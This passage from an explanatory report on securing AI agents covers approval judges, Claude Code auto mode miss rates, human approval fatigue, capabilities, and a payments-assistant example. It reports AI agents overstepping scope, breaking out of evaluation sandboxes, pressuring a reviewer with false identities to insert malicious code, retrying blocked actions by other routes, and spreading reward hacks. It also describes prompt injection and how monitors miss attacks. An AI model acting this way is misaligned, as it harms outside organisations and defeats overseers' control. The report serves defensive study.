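The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a harmless twin with the same request and command. A judge that read the whole conversation but had no evidence of the command's effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. When the judge also received a report of the effects from a trial run, false blocks fell to 1.0% and harmful outcomes to 7.8%. Asking a model to predict the effects instead reduced harmful outcomes to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked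 61.8% of the harmless twins.

The frontier allows this kind of improvement because the judge received new information. However, the report describes only one run, and a program may behave differently the next time.

### Auto mode's error rates

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of these trade-offs in a widely used product. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools and edits inside the project run without review by a judge. Most other actions go to a two-stage judge. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If the answer is no, the second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.

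Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls from its employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, where the agent went further than the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to send data out missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

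The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because a tool that constantly interrupts its users would push them back to working without any checks. The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only about 9 of 52 actions. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic reports that it tried to fix this by rewording the judge's instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewording it tried outweighed the benefits.

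The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the judge to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, the judge can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

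Other tests produced very different rates. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that used deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). Some of these actions would never have reached the judge, but even among the 160 of a kind it reviews, it missed 70.3% of the violations. In the tasks from *Shall We Approve?*, the user asked the agent to run a program with hidden harmful behaviour. Under auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when the researchers replaced its judge with one that received the report of effects. They ran both judges on an OpenAI model, so the comparison mainly tests auto mode's design.

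These results don't contradict the 17% miss rate, because a miss rate depends on the cases tested. The stress tests concentrate on cases where the user's wishes or the command's effects are unclear, while Anthropic's sample comes from ordinary work. This is also why auto mode's comparison with Tether came out differently on the two benchmarks. An operator needs miss rates for cases like the ones the agent will meet.

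### Why a fixed judge falls behind

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical result by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. As NIST describes it, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, meaning text written to make an AI system break its rules.

The proof, which Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, sets out, adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It considers a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it:

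1. Pick a number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*".
2. There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, and infinitely many forbidden prompts. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found one that the checker accepted, and output that prompt.
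4. This program is short, because the only part of it that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n*.
5. A program shorter than *n* has now output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The statement that the checker can't verify is about how complex the prompt is, and the checker could still recognise that prompt as forbidden. A gate that blocks every prompt, for example, lets none through even if it can't verify how complex they are.

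The conclusion is still plausible for judges that interpret language, because small changes easily raised their misses in Ray's test. It doesn't apply to every guardrail, even though Vassilev's definition also includes controls on actions. A prompt may persuade an agent to propose a transfer of 5,000, but a gate that adds up amounts doesn't take the prompt as input, so no wording can make it treat 5,000 as less than 500.

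NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when one succeeds. This advice conflicts with freezing a judge, and Anthropic's experience supports the advice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared some of the attacks that worked. Anthropic strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the project, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

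A frozen judge would have stayed at 12%. But every update can introduce new misses, and a calibrated threshold applies only to the version that produced the scores, so the operator has to recalibrate after each update. The cap doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to separate rules that a program can check from those that need a judge. The operator can then lock the first kind and keep improving the second.

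### People as judges

When a gate asks a person to approve an action, we can measure that person's miss rate and false-block rate as we can for a model. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

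The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests because nearly all the earlier ones were harmless.

A second check helps only if it catches violations that the first one misses. Ray shows that if two judges each miss 10% of violations, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and it is 1% only if their errors are independent. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

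The study probably understates how careful people are in their own work, because the testers used an environment that the researchers had set up and none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Its account omits how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode blocked, and a fair comparison needs that error rate as well as the rate at which they allowed harmful ones.

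Data from ordinary use is consistent with inattention but doesn't prove it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are safe. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may be doing different work.

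Reviews of agents' code show a similar decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. Over roughly the same period, approval of code written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

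The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They think habituation fits the drop in comments better, but reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, a gap that remained after the researchers controlled for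 how often and how long people had used agents. The answers were self-reported, and the participants don't represent developers in general.

### What approvers are shown, and how often

Some of the same evidence suggests that people judge well when a request gives them something substantive to assess. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans. Rejecting a plan often means preferring another approach, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but they show that users read plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected changes line by line were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action without close review. One participant wanted the agent to explain clearly what it had changed before asking for approval.

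People also have information that a model lacks. Most of auto mode's examined misses were mistakes about what the user had agreed to, which only the user knows. That may be why Anthropic, despite its results, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

A request for approval should therefore describe the action's effects. For the payments assistant, it should include the recipient, the amount, the total already sent that day, and whether the account number came from the user's records or from an email, not just the question "Run this payment script?" The gate should take these facts from its own records and not from the agent's explanation, since an attacker who has hijacked the agent also controls what it writes. The approval should apply only to the exact payment described, so that the agent can't change the amount afterwards.

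Designers can also have agents ask for approval less often. The coding agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. At the middle of the system's three levels of autonomy, they need confirmation for other actions that change something and for every computation they submit. At this level they always need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home folder, because doing so could alter their own permissions. Similarly, about two thirds of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when its instructions were ambiguous.

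The best time to ask for approval is just before an action that nobody can undo. If a user can reverse an edit later, little harm comes from approving it by mistake or from not asking at all. The payments assistant could read invoices, draft emails and place payment orders that the user can cancel, all without approval. It would need approval to send money to a new account, or to email an unapproved recipient when the judge isn't confident that the message contains no personal data.

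Requesting approval less often won't by itself make it reliable. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before fatigue had set in. The payments assistant's user may therefore approve a fraudulent transfer even if approval requests are rare. If the gate applies the cap regardless of approval, that mistake can cost at most 500 per recipient per day.

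## Permitted actions that do harm and agents that look for another way

Making the rules impossible to change doesn't prevent harm that the rules permit. If the payments assistant's user approves a fraudulent transfer of 500, the cap limits the loss but doesn't prevent it, because the transfer complies with the cap. Immutable rules also don't stop an agent from looking for another way to do what a gate has blocked, and the gate can catch the new attempt only if it recognises the action and covers the route.

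### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a classic case of harm through permitted actions in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A computer company had a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file:

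1. The user, who had no permission to change the billing file, asked the compiler to write its output there.
2. The compiler passed the file name to the operating system.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in that folder. It could, so the output replaced the billing records.

The operating system applied its rule correctly, but the compiler acted for both the company and the user, and the check didn't establish whose authority the compiler was using for the request. Making the list of permissions unalterable would not have prevented the loss.

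An agent that follows a prompt injection is in the same position as the compiler. The payments assistant has authority to spend its user's money, and it reads text from strangers. If a hidden sentence in an invoice leads it to pay a new account, it uses that authority to carry out a stranger's request. The payment service accepts the payment because the credential is valid.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that identifies a thing and grants access to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but they couldn't give it one for the billing file because they wouldn't have one. The user could likewise give the assistant a capability to pay up to 150 to the plumber's existing account, instead of a credential that can pay anyone. If a hidden instruction named a different account, the capability wouldn't let the assistant pay it.

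This works less well when an agent holds several capabilities at once, because a deceived agent may use the wrong one. It also doesn't help if the plumber overcharges, because a bill of 150 for work worth 90 falls within the authority the user gave.

### Authority wider than the task

Suppose the assistant may edit the file of supplier records, because suppliers change their addresses and banks. A forged email persuades it to replace the plumber's account number, and the next day it pays the plumber's genuine invoice for 450. Both actions were permitted, since the assistant may edit that file and the payment was addressed to an approved supplier and below the cap, but the money went to a thief. Coding agents pose the same problem on a larger scale, because their job is to change files that other people will later run. An agent with permission to edit a program's source code can use it to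 make a repair or to add a hidden flaw.

The operator can often narrow the permission. The assistant could edit a supplier's address but not the account number, or it could propose a new number that takes effect after someone has phoned the supplier. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security managers, calls its version of least privilege "least agency" and suggests estimating possible damage by multiplying scope by severity. With 40 approved suppliers, a cap of 500 for each still lets a hijacked assistant send 20,000 in a day, so the operator also needs the second cap, on the total.

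An agent's permissions can be narrowed only so far, because the job itself requires some authority that the agent could misuse. A coding agent that can't change source code is useless, and no rule about which files it may edit can distinguish a good edit from a bad one. Either someone has to review the edits, or the operator has to rely on the agent to make good ones.

### Harm without an escape

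The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, even though the boundary around the agents held. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

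In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing contributions, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it considered several cases close calls because the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, which separated the agents from the institute's other systems. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools, and had assumed they would use it only for that. This assumption had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and AISI did not revisit it quickly enough. The network rule allowed connections for any purpose, so the agents' actions complied with it.

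These numbers don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. All the runs used one kind of task, the developers' filters against misuse were off, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within its scope. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the overstepping, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge.

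AISI is building finer network controls into these tests, and its staff must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, because its general security monitoring detected the activity only afterwards.

### What an agent does after a block

A blocked agent will often try something else, and usually the operator wants it to. The airline agents that Reddy and colleagues tested completed more tasks because, when a cancellation was refused, they could still find a permitted solution. Persistence is dangerous, though, when the agent looks for another way to produce the forbidden effect. For example, a coding agent that Li and colleagues tested switched tools to complete a forbidden write.

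In Ray's test of judges on a working agent, the strict gate, using the small judge, cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs but blocked 78% of the agent's calls. The lighter gate, using the larger judge, left 30 successful attacks. These totals don't show which attacks succeeded only when a gate was present, so Ray ran 389 tasks with and without each gate and compared the results task by task. For the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

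A gate could produce a new attack by changing the agent's path. For example, if it blocks a harmless search, the agent might instead open a message that contains an injection. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changes what happens next. Some of them may be due to chance, because a model that chooses its words partly at random can behave differently from run to run even without a gate. Either way, subtracting the blocked calls from a record of ungated runs would give the wrong answer.

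Ray also proves that no amount of data from ungated runs can settle the matter in general. Suppose two agents behave identically without a gate and a judge is equally accurate on both. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. The second agent needs more interventions, but the ungated records and the judge's scores are the same for both, so only a test with the gate in place can distinguish them.

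This affects when a gate should block. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is a violation, *w* the cost of blocking a harmless action, and λ the cost of allowing a violation. Let Γ be the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after allowing the action. In Ray's model, the best rule is to block when

λ*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ

Suppose λ is 10, *w* is 1 and *p* is 0.2, so the left side is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If a block doesn't affect what the agent does later, Γ is zero and the gate should block. If a block tends to provoke something worse, Γ might be 1.5, which is more than 1.2, so allowing the action would give a lower expected loss. An operator may reasonably dislike that result, but it follows from letting the gate only allow or block. A gate that can also end the run prevents the later attempts.

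A gate also works better if it takes earlier attempts into account. Ray worked out the best possible policies for a small artificial model in which a blocked agent may retry. With the same 5% limit on risk, a gate that used the whole history had an average cost of 0.55, compared with 0.86 for one that used only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold. The history helps because a third attempt at something similar is more suspicious than a first. That reason is general, but the size of the gain depends on the numbers in this model.

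Capable models respond to blocks in different ways. In an assessment of four incidents in which its models reached outside systems, Anthropic applied Claude Code's auto mode to three of the recorded runs. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, and when the researchers continued the run from a block, the model often tried a similar action and was blocked again. It would have blocked 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's actions, and that model generally stopped attacking the real target after a block. An internal research model rarely continued an attack after a block, but auto mode would have blocked only 7% of its actions because they resembled its assigned exercise. The researchers ran few continuations, so the results don't show how often a model that kept trying would eventually get through.

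Blocking one agent's action may also fail to stop other agents from copying it. In experiments with teams of agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that rejecting a teammate's cheat did little to stop it from spreading. A gate can prevent an action's effect and still leave the attempt visible as an example. Operators who run teams may therefore need to hide rejected attempts from the other agents, though this wouldn't help with agents that arrive at the same idea alone.

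### Two containment failures and what the companies changed

In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI got past their isolation through previously unknown flaws in a shared service the company had placed inside the boundary. In the incidents Anthropic assessed, an evaluation environment that should have been offline was connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude models reached the systems of real organisations.

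OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the guarantee also depended on the shared service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company has since built network controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. It is also moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and using its own models to test the boundaries continuously.

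OpenAI's staff had noticed early signs in May, but the people who later handled the incident didn't know what those signs meant. The company now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. For the most severe alerts, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

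Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task prevents the agent from trying again, which a block alone would not. The company also moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation, and it asks outside testers to do the following:

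- Verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real runs begin.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State the permitted targets, actions and networks in the prompt.
- Monitor each run as it happens and end it if the agent leaves its scope.

Two of these measures, the statement of scope and the check for a solution, are meant to reduce how often the agent tries to cross a boundary, but they don't restrict what it can do.

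### Stating the boundary in the prompt

In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, a test of whether its models leave a sandbox when they can. The researchers built 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a routine maintenance task and placed something useful, such as a file or a credential, outside the sandbox. Some prompts stressed urgency or asked for a thorough search, but none authorised the model to leave.

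Recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox or tried to leave it in 21% to 32% of scenarios, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). When the prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. The same rules helped one older model, Claude Mythos 5, much less. It still went outside in nearly a quarter of the scenarios, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

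OpenAI's production prompt and harness had a comparable effect, making a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But OpenAI changed both at once, so its test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the prompt's wording.

A prompt's influence can fade as the agent works. Anthropic replayed parts of Claude Mythos 5's incident and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. A rule stated once at the start of a long task may therefore give much less protection than a short test would suggest, whereas a gate applies the rule the same way at every step.

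The wording of the prompt matters too. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents falsely told the models that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat whatever they reached as part of a simulation. When Anthropic showed Claude Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, the model judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident it had clearly recognised only 1% as real. Anthropic now recommends replacing claims that there is no access with instructions such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the sandbox turns out to be open.

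Information about permission affects some models' behavior more than information about what is real. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays, it continued to act against the company 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67%), but a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

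### A legitimate way to give up

An agent that can't finish its task and can't stop can do little except try less appropriate methods. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages to each other during the July incident were among those 198. This doesn't prove that impossibility caused the behaviour, since the hardest tasks also take the longest and give agents more time to explore.

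Anthropic ran a more direct experiment, based on an incident in which the internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down on schedule. The researchers replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty, using a command and a valid reason, if it believed a fault had made the task impossible. When the replay started at the point where the model discovered the loss, it took this option within four turns every time. When the replay started later, after the model had begun to consider whether the internet it could reach was real, it did so within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The option therefore works best if the agent knows about it before it starts to look for another way.

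The option must also work. In another of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it from doing so. The model tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into someone else's system.

Siren included a milder alternative, a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that the tool reduced attempts to leave the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. With the tool, an agent that finds a flaw has an acceptable way to respond, and the operator learns what to repair.

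For the payments assistant, a legitimate exit could be a "can't complete" tool that sends the invoice back to the user with a reason. If the cap blocks a payment of 600, the assistant can report the problem instead of splitting the payment between the supplier's two accounts. An agent might give up too easily, so the operator should check how often it uses the tool on tasks it could have finished.

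### What training adds

Training can change how an agent behaves when no instruction covers the situation. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, such as tasks where the model could fool the grader without doing the work. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, that model attacked the imitation outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models Anthropic tested did so. By contrast, adding training environments that reward good conduct made the models less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence, even in scenarios the training hadn't included.

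OpenAI is using similar methods. It says its new training rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely. Other training environments teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stay within their original permissions when they find credentials or new tools.

Newer models have improved, but how much depends on the test. The table compares two versions of Claude Mythos on three tests by Anthropic.

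| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a simulated security challenge with no permitted solution | 82% | 33% |
| Tried to leave a simulated sandbox during software work | 59% | 0% |
| Misused something outside a weakened sandbox (Siren) | 25.8% | 12.7% |

In Siren, which used real but weakened sandboxes and tempting material, Mythos 5.1 misused what it found in about one scenario in eight. Someone who had only the second result might have concluded that the model respects sandboxes. In four still newer models, the rate of misuse was between 0.6% and 1.6%. Anthropic attributes part of this decline to training against crossing boundaries, but can't fully explain it.

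Models may also behave well because they suspect a test. In Siren, the four newest models mentioned this suspicion in 43% to 67% of scenarios and the two older ones in 29% and 36%, according to Clubic. The models that misbehaved least were also the most suspicious. Their restraint may be genuine and their suspicion a side effect of training, or the restraint may partly disappear in ordinary work. But suspicion can make models behave worse too. In the simulated security challenge, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had stated that the environment was a simulation.

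Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests didn't lead it to expect misconduct as severe as in the incidents. It had never run a security exercise that had no solution within scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

### Assuming hostility and relying on disposition

Many security engineers argue that enforcement must assume a hostile agent. Enforcement designed this way works without anyone knowing what the agent intends, and it covers an honest agent that an attacker has hijacked. In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic says that any probabilistic defence has a non-zero miss rate, and it gives this as a reason to limit what an agent can do. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its documentation for agents it hosts, says the model's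 behaviour is not a security control. AISI likewise concludes that containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

Others reply that enforcement alone isn't enough for a capable agent. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but agents found flaws that its engineers had not. ETV Bharat reports that Darya Kaviani, one of Siren's developers, expects models to keep finding unknown flaws even as companies strengthen their systems. Enforcement also can't prevent harm that the rules permit. Anthropic therefore describes secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers and wants the model to behave well when the other layers fail.

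Defenders of enforcement can answer that both companies' failures had ordinary remedies. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and OpenAI's new controls are designed so that a single flaw is no longer enough to cause such a failure. Defenders can also argue that nobody can inspect an agent's disposition the way an engineer can inspect a gate, and that the results for Mythos 5.1 show how misleading a good score can be. The other side can answer that an agent with no permissions is useless. Every permission creates some opportunity for harm, so an operator who grants one is already relying on the agent to some extent.

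Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate how often an agent tests a boundary from what happens when it does. Suppose a sandbox has an unknown flaw that lets 1 in 10 escape attempts succeed. If agents try to escape in 25% of 10,000 runs, 250 will get out. If a better prompt and better training reduce attempts to 2% of runs, 20 will get out. Repairing the flaw would reduce both numbers to zero, but someone has to find it first.

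Siren's combined results fit this reasoning. With rules in the prompt, the reporting tool and auto mode all in use, misuse fell to 0% for five of the six models and to 0.1% for Claude Mythos 5, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*. Anthropic says these measures don't replace correct configuration and repairs. The scenarios also didn't authorise the model to leave, and they didn't include an attacker who adapted to the defences.

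An attacker who controls what the agent reads can cause attempts on purpose, so the 2% in the example wouldn't apply. That is a good reason to set the payments assistant's cap and list of payees as though an attacker already controlled it. Within those limits, a model that flags a changed account number may prevent a loss that the rules would allow. But its good record is not a reason to raise the cap, because the cap limits the loss when the model fails to flag a change.

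## Who may write, change and switch off the rules

The payments assistant's user will eventually have a good reason to raise the cap, such as a genuine plumber's bill for 1,800. If the user can raise it alone, so can anyone who deceives the user. If nobody can raise it, the user will find another way to pay. Making the cap immutable shifts power over the money to whoever controls the underlying system, as investors in an organisation called The DAO discovered in 2016.

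### How Ethereum undid an unchangeable program

The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared record of who owns its currency, ether. Investors exchanged ether for tokens, and the program controlled how the fund could spend the ether and how investors could take it back. Once the program was running, not even the people who wrote it could edit it.

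On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in The DAO's code to take nearly four million ether, worth about $50 million, according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*. The code paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the investor's balance, so the attacker could claim the same money repeatedly. Every withdrawal followed the code as written. The code also imposed a waiting period that kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave others time to respond.

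Ethereum's developers couldn't repair The DAO's program, so they changed the software it ran on. Wilcke set out the plan on 15 July in *To fork or not to fork* (2016). At a chosen point in the shared record, all the ether in The DAO's accounts would move to a new program, where investors could exchange their tokens for ether at a rate of 100 to 1. Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, nor any other single body could decide this. An online poll of ether holders would determine whether Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum, applied the change by default.

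The change took effect on 20 July. It moved about 12 million ether, including money that others had withdrawn to keep it from the attacker. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners, the operators who add entries to the record, were using the changed version. Six days later, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation would use its resources to support that version.

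The DAO's code stayed the same throughout, but it no longer controlled the money. Those who could alter the outcome were the developers who wrote the change, the ether holders who voted, the miners who ran the new software and the foundation that funded further work. The Block says the episode helped establish Ethereum's "social layer", Buterin's term for the people who collectively define the network's priorities. Nobody had written down beforehand how these people should decide, and the poll was announced only five days before the change.

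Anyone who objected could start Geth with an option that rejected the change. A minority did so, and their version, Ethereum Classic, still runs with the original record.

### The case for rigid rules and the case against

The founders of Ethereum Classic published a declaration defending immutability, saying they wanted a network free from censorship, fraud and interference by third parties. A practical argument for their position is that once people have reversed one transaction for a good reason, others will ask them to reverse more, some for worse reasons. Making a rule impossible to change removes this pressure, because nobody has the power to grant such requests.

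The same argument applies to a payment cap. A supplier threatens to stop work tonight, or a manager wants an invoice paid before the end of the month. Each exception may be reasonable, but after twenty of them the cap no longer limits much. A fixed rule is also easier to audit. If the cap was 500 all year, an auditor only has to look for days when payments totalled more than 500. If it changed nine times, the auditor also has to work out which cap applied to each payment.

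The main objection to a rigid rule is that it preserves its mistakes, as the DAO illustrates. A rule can also become outdated if prices rise or a new tool gives the agent another way to pay.

People also work around rules that they can't adjust. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), the policies that come with most versions of Linux for its built-in security mechanisms are either too permissive or too complex to adapt, and operators often disable or bypass them instead of tuning them. If a spending cap stops an assistant from paying a bill for 1,800, its user might similarly give it a second account with no cap, which is worse than a controlled exception.

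For most operators, this last objection outweighs the case for making a rule impossible to change. An operator can reduce the danger of giving in to pressure by making changes slow, visible and dependent on more than one person. The rule can still be corrected legitimately, so users have less reason to go around it.

### What it costs to write the rules

A detailed policy can take a lot of work. SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux), which began at the US National Security Agency, adds rules to the Linux kernel that even a file's owner can't override. The simplified policy it installs by default for individual users still has nearly 40,000 lines of rules, according to *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026).

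The policy is long because SELinux blocks any access that no rule allows, so somebody has to list every kind of access that ordinary programs need. *Rising From the Ashes* gives two reasons why this work is hard to reuse or automate. Each system runs different programs and faces different risks, so rules written for one rarely suit another. Whoever writes the rules also has to understand what a program does, which system calls it makes and how the policy language works.

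Work on a policy continues after the first usable version. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018) traced the SELinux policy in Android phones and found that its complexity had grown exponentially. Android's policy includes "neverallow" rules, which specify access that no other rule may permit, including rules added later. But in November 2018, the rules that allow access and the neverallow rules together covered only 3% of the possible combinations. Android blocked the rest by default, but a later author could permit them without violating a neverallow rule.

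The payments assistant has few tools and three rules, so its policy can be short. A coding agent with a shell would need a longer policy, closer to SELinux's. *Rising From the Ashes* suggests having AI agents observe each program and write its rules, which would greatly reduce the work. But the model-written rules that Xu and colleagues tested let some attacks through and blocked legitimate tasks, so a person or a separate program still has to check what the model writes.

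Operators can find many mistakes in a new policy before enforcing it by running it in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked, such as SELinux's permissive mode. The policy protects nothing in this mode, so the operator should set a date to start enforcing it.

### Raising the cap from 500 to 1,800

A good amendment process treats changes that permit more differently from changes that permit less. A useful way to separate them is Progent's test of whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. Under this test, raising the cap loosens the policy, while lowering it to 300 tightens it.

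Suppose the current policy is version 4, with a cap of 500, and the plumber's bill for 1,800 arrives on Monday. The process could work like this:

1. *Request.* The gate blocks the payment. The assistant can ask for a change and attach the invoice, but it can't write or approve the new policy.
2. *Drafting.* One officer writes version 5. Instead of raising the cap for everyone, it permits a single payment of up to 1,800 to the account already on file for the plumber, and it expires at six o'clock on Friday.
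3. *Approval.* A second officer compares versions 4 and 5, phones the plumber on a number from earlier records, and approves the exact text. The gate requires both officers' signatures.
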